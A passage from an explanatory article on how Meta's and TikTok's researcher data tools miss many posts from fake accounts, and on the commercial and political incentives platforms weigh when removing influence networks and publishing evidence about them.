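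Access to platform data may not be enough to study fake accounts. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) describes a test of the tools that Meta and TikTok already offer. During the 2024 US and 2025 German elections, their team ran fake accounts, recorded every post that Instagram and TikTok recommended to those accounts, and then requested the same posts through the official tools.

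Instagram's tool left out 49% of the posts because it covers only accounts with enough followers. Most fake accounts have almost no followers, so this rule probably excludes much of what someone studying them would want. Within weeks, TikTok's tool had also lost between 18% and 23% of the posts, often because TikTok had removed them for breaking its rules. The loss rate was about twice as high for political posts, and some of the lost posts had millions of views. Researchers studying what a network did before its takedown therefore find the evidence gone. Twitter's old datasets, by contrast, consisted of removed posts.

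The tools also remove most of the technical detail that platforms send to a user's browser, such as labels showing that a post has been demoted or made with AI. X's plan could leave similar gaps. X promises only "appropriate volumes" of data, and it could still block scraping software after dropping the ban on scraping.

### What a company gains and risks

Platforms have commercial reasons to fight spam, because advertisers want to reach real people and users leave a service full of junk. That explains why Facebook acts against about a billion fake accounts in a quarter, but the same commercial reasons give Meta little incentive to look for a small state-run network. If Meta had missed all six of the networks it described to British MPs, its advertisers would probably not have noticed.

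Fake accounts can inflate a platform's audience figures. If Meta deleted every fake account it thinks it has missed, the daily audience Facebook reports would shrink by about 5%. Fake accounts that buy advertisements also bring in money until Meta catches them.

Removing accounts also carries risks that leaving them up does not. People who lose real accounts by mistake can complain or sue, while people fooled by a hidden network seldom find out. Most political networks favour one side, so a takedown usually deprives that side of some support. The Iranian meme accounts mocked Republicans, and the suspected Russian accounts on Telegram and X backed the AfD. Politicians who lose that support can call the removal biased, and the fate of the Stanford programme shows the damage such accusations can do.

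Publishing the evidence adds another risk, because outsiders may disagree with the company's conclusions. A platform may conclude from login records that somebody ran a network from China without knowing whether the Chinese government directed it. When Twitter shared its data, Stanford's researchers could compare the accounts with activity on other sites. DiResta says these comparisons sometimes supported Twitter's conclusions and sometimes didn't.

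Those checks matter most when a platform has a stake in the subject. The accounts X exposed in August were criticising AI data centres, which Musk's companies also build. X may well be right that the accounts were Chinese, but testing who ran them would require their full posting histories and evidence from other services.
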